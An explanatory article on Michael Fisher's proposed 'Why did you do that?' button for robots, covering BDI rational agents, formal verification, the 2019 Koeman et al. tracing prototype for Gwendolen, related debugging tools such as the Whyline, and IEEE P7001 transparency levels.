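# Michael Fisher and the "Why did you do that?" button: how a robot can explain its decisions to users

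## What is the "Why did you do that?" button, and why does Fisher want robots that can answer it?

A "Why did you do that?" button is a proposed robot feature that lets a user ask about something the robot has just done and get an answer in ordinary language. For example, if a household robot leaves the flat shortly before noon and comes back with groceries, its owner might ask why it went out. A useful answer would be that the robot had the goal of serving lunch and believed there was no food in the kitchen. The button doesn't have to be physical, since the owner could also speak or tap a screen. The hard part is building software that can find the reasons for an action and put them into words the owner understands.

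*The “Why did you do that?” Button* (Koeman, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) described a prototype of such software at EMAS, a workshop on engineering multi-agent systems held in Montreal in May 2019. The published version (Koeman, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) followed a year later. Vincent Koeman worked at Delft University of Technology, Koen Hindriks at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, and Louise Dennis, Matt Webster and Michael Fisher at the University of Liverpool. Their method extends debugging tools that Koeman and Hindriks, and separately Michael Winikoff, had developed for programmers.

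Fisher works in formal verification, which uses mathematical analysis to show that a system, or a model of it, meets a precisely stated requirement. Since at least 2013 he has argued that people who rely on autonomous systems, which make their own decisions and act on them without direct human intervention, need to know why those systems choose as they do. The button is one use of a way of building robots that he favours for other reasons too.

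### Where the proposal came from

Fisher had already co-written a paper that proposed the button. Nine philosophers and engineers, including Dennis, spent a week at a seminar in Dagstuhl, Germany, discussing how to engineer machines that behave ethically and what such machines should disclose, and to whom. In *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017) suggested giving people who live with assistive robots a button that makes the robot explain, perhaps aloud, why it took its previous action. They expected the software to be fairly easy to write for a system with a fixed set of responses, but possibly hard for one that learns its ethics.

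They paired the button with a more ambitious facility, "What would you do?". Some experimental robots simulate the results of their possible actions before choosing one. A user with access to that simulation could give the robot a hypothetical situation and watch on a laptop or tablet how it would act. While the button needs a record of the past, this facility needs a working model of situations that have not happened and a much more elaborate interface.

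Koeman and colleagues name two other advocates of the button: Jacob Turner, in his book *Robot Rules* (2019), and the ethics initiative of IEEE, the international engineers' association. IEEE later wrote a standard on transparency. Fisher (2019) pointed his audience to the draft, then called P7001, in his London talk *Verifiable Autonomy and Responsible Robotics*.

*IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft, which grades transparency from 0 to 5, separately for users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators and lawyers. For users of robots, level 1 is a manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances, and level 2 turns the manual into an interactive visualisation or simulation. Level 3 is the button, a function that explains the robot's previous action in displayed or spoken text. Level 4 is a function that answers "what would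 you do if …?" questions. Level 5 was still undefined in that paper, but *Mind The Gap* (Schor, Norval and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs and context. Schor, Norval and colleagues worked from an August 2021 draft and found no significant changes, for their purposes, in the final text, IEEE (2022).

None of this requires a manufacturer to fit the button. A system complies if it reaches level 1 for a single group, and a designer may choose among the user levels instead of working through them in order. In an example about a fictional company that wants to sell cleaning robots to hospitals, Winfield and colleagues see no need for levels 3 and 4, because the robot has few behaviours and can indicate them with lights and sounds. They also judged in 2021 that both levels went beyond the state of the art in robotics. When Schor and colleagues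 put the standard's recommendations to designers, many did not find them particularly appropriate. Winfield and Dennis both helped to write the 2017 paper, so the button has fewer advocates than the number of documents suggests.

### Beliefs, goals, plans and intentions

The 2019 prototype works only for robots whose high-level choices are made by a particular kind of program, which Fisher calls a rational agent and Koeman and colleagues call a "cognitive agent". In *Verifiable Autonomy*, Fisher (2015) requires such an agent to have "explicit reasons" for its choices and to be able to give them when somebody needs an explanation. The most common way of building one is called BDI, for beliefs, desires and intentions. These terms refer to parts of the program and don't imply that a robot has a mind.

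Fisher's slides contain a small rule for getting a meal. Adapted to the household robot, it might look like this:

```
Goal(serve lunch) : Belief(have money), Belief(kitchen empty)
    <- Goal(reach shop), Action(buy food), Goal(return home),
       Action(serve lunch), +Belief(lunch served)
```

A rule of this kind is a plan. The part before the colon is the event that triggers the plan, here the arrival of a goal. The part between the colon and the arrow is the guard, a condition that must follow from the agent's beliefs and goals before it can use the plan. The steps come after the arrow. Some are actions, and others are further goals that need their own plans. The last step adds a new belief.

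Beliefs are the agent's information about itself, other agents and its surroundings, and they may be incomplete or wrong. Desires are its long-term goals. An intention is a goal or event that the agent is dealing with now, together with the steps it still has to take. When the robot is halfway home from the shop, its intention is to serve lunch, and the remaining steps are to walk the rest of the way and serve the food. For weeks it may also have had the goal of cleaning the windows without forming an intention to do it.

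These parts of the program already contain an answer to the owner's question. The robot left the flat because that was a step in a plan, and it used the plan because it had the goal and its beliefs satisfied the guard. If there was actually a pot of soup at the back of the fridge, the answer would still include the robot's belief that the kitchen was empty, and the owner would know that this belief was wrong.

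### The pilot and the autopilot

Besides deciding to go shopping, the robot has to steer, stay upright at the kerb and avoid pedestrians. Fisher uses separate software for decisions and for movement, in what he calls a hybrid agent architecture. A rational agent makes the discrete, high-level decisions, such as which goal to pursue. Conventional feedback control systems, which measure what is happening and continually correct it, handle movement, path following and obstacle avoidance.

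Fisher compares this to an aircraft in both the 2015 and the 2019 slides. An autopilot can hold a course, keep the plane steady and plan a route around obstacles. The human pilot decides where to go, when to change route and what to do in an emergency. In Fisher's design, the rational agent takes over the pilot's decisions and the autopilot keeps doing the same tasks.

There is also an engineering case for the split. The traditional alternative is a hybrid automaton, a single model in which each state has its own equations of motion and the system jumps from state to state. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018) argue in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* that such models scale poorly as the decisions become more complex, and that it can be difficult to extract a high-level account of why the system did something.

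The split also limits what the button can explain. An explanation from the agent covers only the agent's own decisions, so the owner can learn why the robot went to the shop, but not why it swerved on the way. The button may not be able to fully explain planning either. In a 2014 interview, *Michael Fisher on verifying autonomous systems*, Fisher told Muehlhauser that in his group's approach the planners were separate low-level modules, which the agent calls before deciding between the options they produce. Such an agent could explain why it chose one route over another, but not how the planner produced either route.

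Fisher said in the same interview that he had only anecdotal information about how many real systems are built this way. Engineers in aerospace and the car industry had given him the impression that separate decision-making modules were becoming more common, but he was unsure about robotics.

### From transparency to trust

Fisher argues that when people hand decisions to software, they have to ask why a robot picks an action as well as which action it will take. An automatic machine runs through prescribed activities, whereas an autonomous one, as he uses the word in the 2019 talk, decides according to what it believes about its situation at the time, so its beliefs and motivations affect what it does. Two household robots might both go to the shop at noon, one because the kitchen is empty and the other because it is noon. On the first day that the kitchen is full at noon, only the second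 will go, and an owner who has only watched them could not predict this.

Under the heading "No Psychiatrists for Robots?", he then observes that machines have an advantage over people because engineers can, at least in principle, open up an autonomous system's program and find out exactly what it is "thinking", what choices it has and why it takes the ones it does. Nobody can do that with a human pilot, whose reasons others must infer from words and behaviour. But in a 2013 paper that Muehlhauser quotes, Fisher and his co-authors wrote that systems under the control of neural networks, genetic algorithms or complex control systems can also act autonomously, "yet the reasons for their actions are often quite opaque". So the advantage belongs to systems that engineers have built with explicit reasons in them. Charisi and colleagues wrote that a human-friendly explanation from a sufficiently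 complex system has to be a partly inaccurate simplification or "a complete lie".

Fisher thinks being able to read the code is still not enough, because it can be hard or impossible to work out how an adaptive component will behave from its implementation alone. He wants each component to come with a specification, a concise and formal description of its expected behaviour. Writing the specification brings its own difficulty, which Fisher concedes jokingly. He asks where requirements come from, answers "They don't!", and lists what a verifier might have to check instead, such as whether the system is safe, usable or nice.

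Fisher distinguishes trust, which he calls complex and subjective, from trustworthiness, which he says has at least two components. Reliability is whether the robot works dependably and predictably, and beneficiality is whether it is trying to help us and not to harm us. Tests and operating records are mostly evidence of reliability, and a robot could predictably pursue a goal that its owner would reject. Fisher thinks the rational agent helps most with beneficiality. If engineers build the system so that its intentions are visible, and then formally verify it, people can have much more confidence in both components.

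One of his examples shows what such evidence might look like. An agent ranks its ethical concerns, with saving life first, then saving animals, then saving property. The verifier then shows that whenever the agent chooses an action that violates one of these concerns, every available alternative would have violated one at least as serious.

This last step is the most open to dispute. It is persuasive for BDI programs, because the goal an inspector finds is the one the program acts on, with no others behind it. But a programmer can give a harmful goal a harmless name, and a well-meant goal can do damage when the agent's beliefs are false. Exposed intentions are therefore good evidence of what a robot is trying to do, but weaker evidence that its owner will be better off. Whether such explanations lead users to trust a robot more, or should, is a separate, empirical question.

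Fisher titles one slide "Explainability for Free". A rational agent represents its goals and beliefs as symbols, reasons about them and records the options it considered, so in his view the design already provides answers to "why did you do that?" and even "what will you do next, and why?". Winfield and colleagues, including Dennis, write that transparency "does not come for free" and that designers have to put it in. The two statements are compatible if designers put it in by choosing this architecture. Even so, "free" understates the work involved. Koeman and colleagues note that people often recommend such agents because they can, in principle, explain themselves, but that little research had gone into producing the explanations. Koeman's team had to add the recording to the Agent Infrastructure Layer, the toolkit underneath their programming language, and then write the software that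 turns records into answers.

### One decision or every possible run

Explanation and formal verification both use the agent's explicit reasons, but an explanation covers one decision the robot has already made, while verification covers every run that a model or program could produce, including runs that never happen.

The usual technique is model checking. An engineer states a requirement in logic, and software tests it against all possible executions of a model of the system. Program model checking tests the code itself, so there is no separate model that might differ from the program, but it is typically much slower. *Gwendolen*, the language of the 2019 prototype, has a program model checker. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) points out that the check covers the code the agent will run in operation, and that engineers do it beforehand,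 so it does not reduce the robot's performance.

The requirement also shifts from what happens to what the agent believes. A traditional safety requirement has the form □¬bad, where □ means "at all future moments", so nothing bad ever happens. Dennis and colleagues replace it with □**B**¬bad, where **B** means "the agent believes that". Under this requirement, the agent always believes that nothing bad is happening, so it never deliberately picks an option it believes is unsafe. Engineers can check this without modelling the physical world, by giving the agent every combination of incoming information and looking at what it decides. However, any guarantee covers the system's decisions but not their effects.

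Fisher's example in the London talk is a robot that assists an elderly person at home. A verifier might prove that the robot will always try to wake the person when it believes there is a fire. If the robot wakes the person at three in the morning, the proof is of little use for finding out why, but the person can ask the robot and learn that it believed there was a fire. Only the proof shows that the robot would do the same tomorrow during a different task. Neither the proof nor the robot's answer shows whether the smoke detector works.

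### Whether a large agent stays readable

In the 2014 interview, Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, raised an objection with Fisher. He said a logical system with 200 rules might well be more transparent than a Bayes net (a network of linked probabilities) with 200 nodes, but that this was less obvious with 100,000 rules and 100,000 nodes. A user can at least query the network for the probability it gives to a statement, he argued, while a rule-based system may offer no equivalent.

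Fisher answered that high-level rules "remain relatively transparent even as their numbers increase", but that proof methods scale badly. Verifying a very large agent is likely to be infeasible, so the aim is to keep the agent as small as possible and leave most of the system's complexity to the layers below. He hoped that a suitable logical language would reduce the 100,000 rules to 1,000 or even 100.

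That figure was a hope, and the claim about readability is also open to question. The combined effect of many rules may be unclear even when each rule is clear. Koeman and colleagues, including Fisher, acknowledge that BDI programs are hard to debug. They add that an agent's behaviour can be difficult to understand even when nothing is wrong, because events combine in unexpected ways and the agent may be handling several at once. This is less of a problem for the button than for a full audit, since an answer about one action has to cite only the few rules that led to it. Keeping the agent small has another drawback, which is that the button can't explain anything engineers move into the lower layers. Fisher also expected the agent to grow more complex as applications became more sophisticated.

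There is little sign that Fisher has since changed his mind, though no recent statement of his own settles the question. In 2023 he and Dennis published a book subtitled *Using Rational Agents to Provide Assurance about Decisions Made by Machines*, which is cited in *Safe-ROS* (2025), a design for robots in safety-critical work. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, June 2026) reports on a 2024 workshop in which Fisher, by then at the University of Manchester, took part. It describes the choice of method as a compromise between symbolic approaches such as rational agents, which are often more transparent and easier to verify, and sub-symbolic ones such as machine learning, which typically scale better. Attempts to combine the two exist, according to the report, but the problems of reliability remain. This is close to what Fisher told Muehlhauser twelve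 years earlier, although it is the workshop's collective view and he may not agree with every part of it.

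## How does the robot keep a record of its reasoning?

To explain why a household robot went to the shop, software has to work backwards from the action to the decision behind it. Programmers usually work forwards. They set a breakpoint, a place in the code where the program pauses, and run the program from there to see what happens. Koeman and colleagues name this mismatch as the first difficulty in producing explanations. A log file written during the run would solve it, but the second difficulty is that logs tend to be long and writing them can slow the program down a lot, especially if they have to contain everything somebody might need to understand a decision.

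Running the robot again is a poor substitute for a log, because its surroundings will have changed and it may do something else. Software can't simply run the program in reverse either. If the robot now believes that the kitchen is empty, its present state doesn't show whether it already believed this a minute ago.

### Asking programs "why?"

The team's method comes from research on debugging. Amy Ko and Brad Myers built the Whyline, a tool that lets programmers choose "why did" and "why didn't" questions about what their program has just done. The first version worked with Alice, a simple language for making animated 3D worlds. *Designing the Whyline* (2004) describes a user study in which nine master's students had 90 minutes to program a Pac-Man game, five with the Whyline and four without. The Whyline cut the time spent on the six debugging problems that came up in both groups by an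 average factor of 7.8. The exact factor means little because the study had so few participants and the designers kept improving the tool between sessions, but the effect was clearly large.

Ko and Myers ran a better test on a version for the programming language Java, described in *Finding Causes of Program Output with the Java Whyline* (2009). They asked 20 master's students to investigate two real faults in a 150,000-line program, ten using the Whyline and ten using breakpoints. All ten Whyline users solved the first problem, compared with three of the others, and they were about twice as fast. Four Whyline users and none of the others solved the second, harder problem. None of the students knew the code beforehand, and neither group could edit it, so developers working on their own programs might gain less.

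Ko and Myers report in *Extracting and Answering Why and Why Not Questions about Java Program Output* (2010), however, that recording in the Java version slowed interactive programs by a factor of 2 to 8, and programs such as compilers by a factor of 10 to 20. It was also impractical to record more than a few minutes. That may be enough for a programmer who can reproduce a fault on demand, but a robot's owner might ask about something that happened hours earlier.

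Hindriks (2012), in *Debugging is explaining*, proposed "why" questions for agent programs. He argued that such a program's behaviour basically has two sources: the beliefs and goals from which the agent derives its actions, and the evaluation of the program's rules. An explanation can therefore refer to these instead of thousands of small computations. Winikoff (2017), in *Debugging Agent Programs with "Why?" Questions*, credits Hindriks with the first such proposal for agents, and thinks he was probably unaware of the Whyline. Hindriks sketched the questions and answers informally, apparently without implementing them. Winikoff defined them formally and implemented them for a language like AgentSpeak, another BDI language, with a trace that included the agent's choice between plans.

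### Storing changes instead of whole states

Neither proposal settled how to record a long run with little overhead. *Omniscient Debugging for Cognitive Agent Programs* (Koeman, Hindriks and Jonker, 2017) addresses this problem for GOAL, the agent language that Hindriks had used. Omniscient debugging records a run so that a programmer can inspect the program's state at any earlier moment.

The smallest record contains only the agent's external inputs, such as sensor readings and messages. To recover an earlier state, the debugger runs the program again with the same inputs. Going back even one step means rerunning almost everything up to that point, and the second run will differ from the first if the agent chooses at random or if several agents take turns in an unpredictable order. The debugger could instead store the agent's complete state at every step, which makes any moment easy to inspect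 but takes a lot of time and space.

Koeman, Hindriks and Jonker chose to store the changes to the agent's beliefs and goals, along with the inputs. The debugger can then reconstruct a state by applying or undoing these changes, much as a chess player can set up any position in a game from the list of moves.

The tracer has to record the changes that happened, which may differ from the changes the program called for. Suppose a rule tells the agent to add a belief it already has. Nothing changes, so a debugger that undid the instruction would delete a belief the agent held before. Some changes also happen without any instruction, as when GOAL automatically removes a goal that the agent has achieved. For these reasons the tracer must be part of the interpreter, the software that runs agent programs. To keep delays short, the tracer puts its entries in a queue, and a separate process moves them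 to files.

To measure how much keeping a record slows an agent down, the three researchers had four agents control characters in the fast-moving video game Unreal Tournament 3. They ran ten one-minute games with each method and counted reasoning cycles, the passes through the loop in which an agent takes in information and decides what to do. The table gives the average totals for the four agents.

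| What the tracer stored | Reasoning cycles in one minute | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3,256 | none |
| Inputs only | 3,266 | 8 MB |
| Inputs and changes of state | 2,974 | 16 MB |
| Inputs, changes and positions in the source code | 2,937 | 21 MB |
| Full states | 316 | 1,560 MB |

Recording changes reduced the number of cycles the agents completed by about 9%, while storing full states reduced it by about 90% and took nearly a hundred times as much space. Using the recorded changes, the debugger could return from the end of a one-minute run to its beginning in half a second. Storage grew steadily with time, so a robot with one equally busy agent would produce a little under 6 GB a day. That is manageable, although Koeman and colleagues do not discuss how long a robot should keep its trace.

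Earlier omniscient debuggers for the general-purpose languages Java and Smalltalk slowed programs down by factors of between 2 and 300. The GOAL tracer slows programs down by a factor of 1.1. Koeman, Hindriks and Jonker warn that the comparison is only rough because each team tested different programs. But there is good reason to expect a large gap, since the other tools record low-level computations and the GOAL tracer records only events in the agent's decision-making.

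A slower agent might also behave differently, and the trace would then describe behaviour that the recording had caused. The researchers therefore took 126 agent systems that first-year students had written for a simulated block-moving task, and checked whether the same tests failed with and without tracing. In almost 23,000 runs, excluding a few extreme cases, every failure reappeared and tracing introduced no new ones. Systems with several agents needed 11 runs on average before all their known failures had reappeared, and a few needed as many as 300. An owner who asked a robot to repeat a task to see why it went wrong could therefore need many attempts before the failure happened again.

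All these figures are for GOAL. Koeman and colleagues reused the storage method more or less directly, but they give no figures for slowdown or file size in their own version. Their version records more about each decision, including the plans that the agent could have used and the current contents of its intentions, so the slowdown could well be higher than 9%.

### The toolkit and the language

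The team installed the tracing in the Agent Infrastructure Layer (AIL), a set of Java classes for building BDI languages. AIL supplies structures for beliefs, goals, plans and intentions, and each language adds its own reasoning cycle. Gwendolen is the most mature of these languages. *The MCAPL Framework Manual 2024* (Dennis, 2024) also lists a version of GOAL and a variant of Gwendolen for systems that combine an agent with conventional control software.

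GOAL's tracer was also written in Java, so the team could reuse much of its storage code. They put the recording commands into the parts of the AIL that carry out the reasoning cycle, so a programmer can switch tracing on without adding anything to the agent program.

A Gwendolen intention is a stack of steps, each stored with the event that put it there. *Gwendolen Semantics* (Dennis, 2017) gives the example of a robot whose goal is to clean a room. Its intention has two steps, going to the room and then vacuuming it. When the robot commits to the first step, the goal of going to the room appears on top of the stack with a marker meaning "no plan yet". If the room is upstairs, a plan might replace the marker with two new steps, reaching the stairs and then reaching the room. Vacuuming stays at the bottom until the robot has dealt with everything above it.

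### One turn of the reasoning cycle

Koeman and colleagues describe a simplified cycle with five stages, leaving out a sixth that handles messages. The household robot might go through them as follows when its intention to serve lunch has no plan yet:

1. The agent selects an intention. By default it puts the one it has just worked on at the back of a queue and takes the one at the front, in this case serving lunch. The tracer records the selection.
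2. The agent looks for usable plans by checking triggers and guards. It finds the shopping plan, because it believes that it has money and that the kitchen is empty. The tracer records each successful check of a guard and the resulting set of plans. Had the intention already contained a next step, the only option would have been to continue with it.
3. The agent chooses a plan, by default the first usable one in the program, and puts its steps on the intention. The tracer records the choice.
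4. The agent carries out the top step. Here the step is to take on the goal of reaching the shop, so that goal goes on top of the intention without a plan, and the tracer records the change. If the step were an action, the tracer would record the action. If it added or removed a belief, the agent would also create a new intention, so that other plans could react to the news, and the tracer would record that.
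5. The agent perceives. It compares the latest information from its sensors with its beliefs and creates an intention for each belief it needs to add or remove. The tracer records these new intentions, but the beliefs themselves change only when the intentions get their turn in a later cycle.

The agent then starts again at the first stage. Each cycle carries out only one step, so the trace soon becomes long. In one of the toolkit's tutorial examples, just taking on the goal of holding some rubble produces six entries. Koeman and colleagues acknowledge that the log is much more verbose than an explanation needs to be.

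### Why beliefs and goals were not enough

The GOAL tracer concentrated on changes in beliefs and goals. This suits GOAL, whose plans are, as Winikoff puts it, essentially pairs of a condition and a response. But a Gwendolen plan can have many steps, and the agent may carry out the last one long after choosing the plan. By the time the household robot pays for the food, a neighbour may have stocked the kitchen and the robot may have received a message about it. The robot's beliefs when it pays would then do little to explain why it is buying food.

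More than one plan may also fit the robot's beliefs and goals. If the robot's program had two plans for ordering a delivery, both with the same guard, a record of beliefs and goals would show that both plans were possible but not which one the robot used. Koeman and colleagues found that they needed information from both the second and third stages of the cycle to identify the plan behind a given step.

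Much of this had precedents. Koeman, Hindriks and Jonker had pointed out that a tracer for a language with plans and intentions would also need to record changes to those. Winikoff's traces covered the choice of plan, but he assumed that an agent finishes one plan before doing anything else. Gwendolen agents switch between intentions, so the 2019 team had to add a way to keep the intentions separate.

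Suppose the robot is serving lunch and cleaning the bedroom, and both plans include opening the hall door. It chooses its lunch plan, then its cleaning plan, and then opens the door to go to the shop, which is part of the lunch plan. A program that searched the record for the latest plan to include opening the door would find the cleaning plan and give the owner the wrong reason. Comparing the contents of the intentions would not reliably prevent this, because they change whenever the robot adds or completes a step. The team therefore gave each intention an identity number that stays the same while its contents change. If serving lunch is intention 1 and cleaning is intention 2, the entry for opening the door belongs to intention 1, and the search can ignore any plan the robot chose for intention 2.

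### A trial in a second language

Koeman and colleagues tested whether the tracing depends on Gwendolen by switching it on for another AIL language, a reimplementation of a BDI library for Python. They made no adjustments for the new language. Their simple test program stops a small Pi2Go robot when somebody presses a switch on its side.

In the trace, the agent comes to believe that there is an obstacle on the left and that somebody has pressed the switch. It then finds two usable plans, one for stopping and one for printing a sensor reading, and chooses to stop. A programmer can follow this sequence, but the plans appear as raw code full of brackets and vertical bars because nobody had written software to print them more legibly for this language.

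The trial supports the team's claim that the recording is generic, but it covered only one very small program, written in a language that shares Gwendolen's toolkit. The trial produced a trace but no explanations, because the software that derives answers works only for Gwendolen.

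## How does the record become an answer that a user can understand?

Most of a trace is irrelevant to any one question, so Koeman and colleagues produce an answer in two steps. The software first picks out a chain of reasons, a small set of entries that are directly connected even if they are far apart in the trace. It then puts the chain into ordinary language.

### From an event to its reasons

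Koeman and colleagues write the first step as a function, why(e_N, T), which stands for the question "Why did event e happen at step N of trace T?" The function also accepts a belief or a goal, since an owner may want to know why the robot believed or wanted something at a certain moment. It returns earlier events, joined by "because" and "and".

Which events the software looks for depends on the question:

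| Question | Reason to look for in the trace |
|---|---|
| Why did the agent perform this action? | It had selected a plan that contains the action. |
| Why did it select this plan? | It had found the guard true, and the triggering event had occurred. |
| Why did it believe this? | It had created an intention to add the belief, or the programmer had supplied the belief at the start. |
| Why did it have this goal? | It had posted the goal to an intention, or created an intention to add it. |
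| Why did it post this goal? | It had selected a plan that contains the goal, or created an intention to post it. |
| Why did it create this intention? | The program started with that goal or belief, the agent perceived something, or a plan called for it. |

In slightly simplified notation, the rules for the first two questions are:

```
why(act(a, k)_N, T)     = sel(e, ds, k)_N′  because  why(sel(e, ds, k)_N′, T)
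                          where a is one of the steps ds

why(sel(e, ds, k)_N, T) = guard(g, k)_N′  and  event(e, k)_N″
```

The letter a stands for the action, k for the number of the intention, e for the event that triggers the plan, ds for the plan's steps and g for its guard. N′ and N″ are positions earlier than N. Every reason comes before the thing it explains, so the chain must end, either at a perception or at something the agent had when the program started.

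When several entries match a rule, the software takes the most recent one. If the robot has gone shopping twice this week, the explanation of the second trip uses the reasons recorded for that trip. The rules for actions and for plan choices also require the matching entries to have the same intention number, which prevents the mix-up between the lunch plan and the cleaning plan over the hall door. The rule for beliefs doesn't require this, because all of an agent's intentions share the same beliefs.

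### A robot that lifts rubble

An invented trace, modelled on the rubble-lifting robot in the 2019 paper, shows the rules at work. The robot is on a grid, at square (5,5), where there is some rubble. Its program has one goal, to be holding rubble, and one plan for reaching it, with the guard at(5,5) and the single step lift_rubble. Without the entries that play no part in the answers, apart from one, the trace is:

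1. The agent creates intention 1, with the initial goal of holding rubble.
2. It posts the goal to intention 1, which now needs a plan.
3. It perceives its position and creates intention 2, to add the belief at(5,5).
4. It adds the belief.
5. It finds that the guard at(5,5) is true for a plan of intention 1.
6. It selects that plan.
7. It performs lift_rubble.

Somebody now asks, "Why did you lift the rubble?" The software starts at entry 7. The rule for actions sends it back to the latest selection, within intention 1, of a plan that contains lift_rubble, and it finds entry 6. The rule for plan choices then asks for a guard and a triggering event, and the software finds entries 5 and 2. The chain is

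```
7 because 6, and 6 because (5 and 2)
```

The robot lifted the rubble because it had selected a plan that included lifting it. It selected that plan because it had the goal of holding rubble and believed it was at (5,5).

The user might next ask, "Why do you believe you are at (5,5)?" The software looks for the latest intention that the agent created to add this belief and finds it in entry 3, which belongs to intention 2, although the action belonged to intention 1. The reason for entry 3 is perception, so the answer is that the robot perceived its position. If the user asks, "Why did you have this goal?", the software finds entry 2, where the agent posted the goal, and then entry 1, where it created the intention. The reason for entry 1 is the start of the program, so the answer is that the robot has had this goal from the beginning, and the user has nothing further to ask.

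Entry 4 appears in none of the answers, because the reason for the belief is in entry 3.

The invented program is simpler than the tutorial programs in Dennis's manual, and this affects the answers. In one tutorial program, the goal of holding rubble only makes the robot travel to a square where there might be some. If it sees rubble there, that new belief triggers a separate plan to lift it, with the robot's position as the guard. Under the 2019 rules, the explanation is that the robot lifted the rubble because it had come to believe there was rubble on the square and believed that it was on that square itself. Both beliefs came from perception, so asking about them never brings up the goal that sent the robot to the square.

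In a later tutorial program, the programmer adds the goal of holding rubble to the guard to stop the robot from picking up rubble it has just put down. As a side effect, the explanation would improve, because it would include the goal. Two programs can therefore make the robot lift the same piece of rubble in the same circumstances but produce different explanations, both accurate. A programmer who wants helpful answers has to think about them while writing the plans.

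### Where an answer stops

The software could follow every chain back to the start of the program, but Koeman and colleagues judged that end users would not want this. They set two default stopping points: the reasons why the agent selected a plan, and the reason why it created an intention. The answer about the rubble stopped at entries 5 and 2, where it reached the reasons why the agent selected a plan.

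The prototype underlines parts of an explanation in blue so that a user can ask for more detail. In the team's rubble example, clicking one of these asks why the robot believes at(5,5). The team shows only this one follow-up, and the software apparently could not yet follow a whole chain of explanations this way. The team added three questions, about actions, beliefs and goals, to the window where programmers look through traces, but there was no actual button.

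The stopping points keep answers short, but they can cut off the part the owner wanted. In the shopping example, the plan for serving lunch contains the goal of reaching the shop, which has its own plan, with steps such as leaving the flat. An owner who asks why the robot left the flat would first learn that it had the goal of reaching the shop. The owner would then have to ask why it had that goal to hear about the empty kitchen and the lunch. The more finely a programmer divides a task into goals, the more questions the owner must ask to reach the goal that explains the others. Always going back one more plan would help in this case but would make many other answers too long.

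### From code to phrases

At this point the chain still consists of expressions such as +!holding(rubble) and at(5,5). The symbols are part of Gwendolen and mean the same in every program, so the team could translate them once, with "+!" becoming "added the goal". Programmers make up predicates such as "holding" and "at" for one application, so each application needs its own predicate dictionary, which pairs every predicate with a phrase that has gaps for the details. In Koeman and colleagues' example, state(X) becomes "the robot is in state X". For the invented robot, at(X,Y) might become "the robot is at square (X,Y)".

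The software also uses the same dictionary for the trace itself. Developers often prefer something more compact than full sentences, and the software can print the chain of reasons in more than one style because the chain exists before anyone puts it into words. Dennis's manual describes a setting that prints a Gwendolen program's log in something closer to natural language, and suggests that programmers try both styles to see which they prefer.

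Replacing one expression at a time has limits. In a program for inspecting oil rigs from the air, the dictionary turned enactRoute(route2, t2) into "enact route2 with target t2". That is easier to read, but it helps only readers who know which route and target these are. The prototype also displayed variables and their values separately instead of putting the values into the sentence, so readers had to match them up themselves. The team listed this as something to improve.

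"The robot is in state X" states as fact something the agent only believes. Unless the rest of the sentence includes "believed", the owner loses the information that would reveal a mistake. A careless dictionary entry could do more harm. If its writer swapped the two coordinates in the phrase for at(X,Y), the software would find the right reasons but misstate them every time. Formal verification of the agent program would not catch the error, because the dictionary plays no part in the agent's decisions.

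### Winikoff's answers for programmers

The 2019 rules adapt a method that Winikoff designed for people debugging their own programs. He starts from the principle that an explanation of an action is an earlier point in the run where a different choice would have prevented the action. By this principle, a way of answering questions is complete if it can find every such point. He left the formal statement and proof of a completeness result for later work.

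An action usually depends on many earlier choices, and a list of them all would be useless. Winikoff's system reports the closest ones first and lets the programmer ask "why?" again about each. He remarks that parents of young children will know this process and the need for a final "because", which in his system is "because that was the initial goal that you specified".

For a step S in a plan, the answer has three parts:

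```
why(S at N) = the triggering event occurred at N₀
              and the agent had reason to select this plan at N₀
              and every step before S in the plan succeeded
```

The agent takes the first plan in the program that it can use, so the second part covers earlier plans for the same event as well as the chosen plan's true guard. For each earlier plan, the answer gives the reason the agent did not use it, which is either that its guard was false or that the agent had tried it and failed. The third part also breaks down further. An action succeeds if its precondition holds, meaning whatever has to be true in the world for the action to work, while adding or removing a belief always succeeds.

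Winikoff shows the method on a simulated agent that has to find coloured blocks in four rooms and deliver a red, a yellow and a blue one, in that order. The first two deliveries go well. The agent then picks up a blue block, walks to a second blue block and tries to pick that up too, which fails because it is already holding one. A programmer asks why it tried. The answer is that:

- the agent had the goal of delivering blocks;
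- it believed that the second block was blue, that blue was the next colour and that it was not holding the second block;
- the earlier plan, which ends the task, did not apply because there was still a block to deliver;
- the step before, going to the block, had succeeded.

The programmer then asks why the agent believed the conditions in the second item. All three held from the moment it put down the yellow block, because this made blue the next colour and the other two conditions were already true. One of those two, that the agent was not holding the second block, had been true since the start of the run, but the programmer expected it to become false when the agent picked up the first blue block. The programmer can now easily see that the guard mistakenly checks whether the agent is holding the particular block it wants, when it should check whether the agent is holding any block.

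This is one small program, and Winikoff did not test the method on users. The example shows how the questions lead a programmer back to a faulty condition, and how much the person asking has to understand. The software's raw answers were nested logical expressions with step numbers such as 12142, and the English versions in his paper are translations.

### Shorter answers and their price

Koeman and colleagues left the success of earlier steps out of the robot's answers because they thought end users would not generally regard "and the parts of the plan before this succeeded" as part of an explanation. They cite no study for this, but it is plausible. An owner who asks why the robot bought food doesn't need to hear that it first got through the shop's door. The team expected to need some of this information for "why not" questions, where the failure of an earlier step may be the whole answer.

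Their rule for plan choices also leaves out the plans that came earlier in the program, which is a more serious omission. Suppose the household robot has two plans for serving lunch. The first is to cook, and its guard is that there is food in the kitchen. The second is to order a delivery, and its guard is simply "True", which Gwendolen allows. If the kitchen is empty, the robot orders a delivery. Under the 2019 rules, its reasons are that it had the goal of serving lunch and that the delivery plan's guard, which always holds, was true. The owner would learn much more from Winikoff's version, which adds that the cooking plan did not apply because there was no food.

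A programmer can avoid the problem by writing "the kitchen is empty" into the guard of the second plan. Otherwise, the 2019 answer lists things the plan needed but omits the fact that determined the choice. The full list, however, might include 19 unused plans if the agent has 20 for the same event, and most of them would not interest the owner. A sensible compromise might be to mention an earlier plan only when the selected plan's own guard is trivial, though neither method does this.

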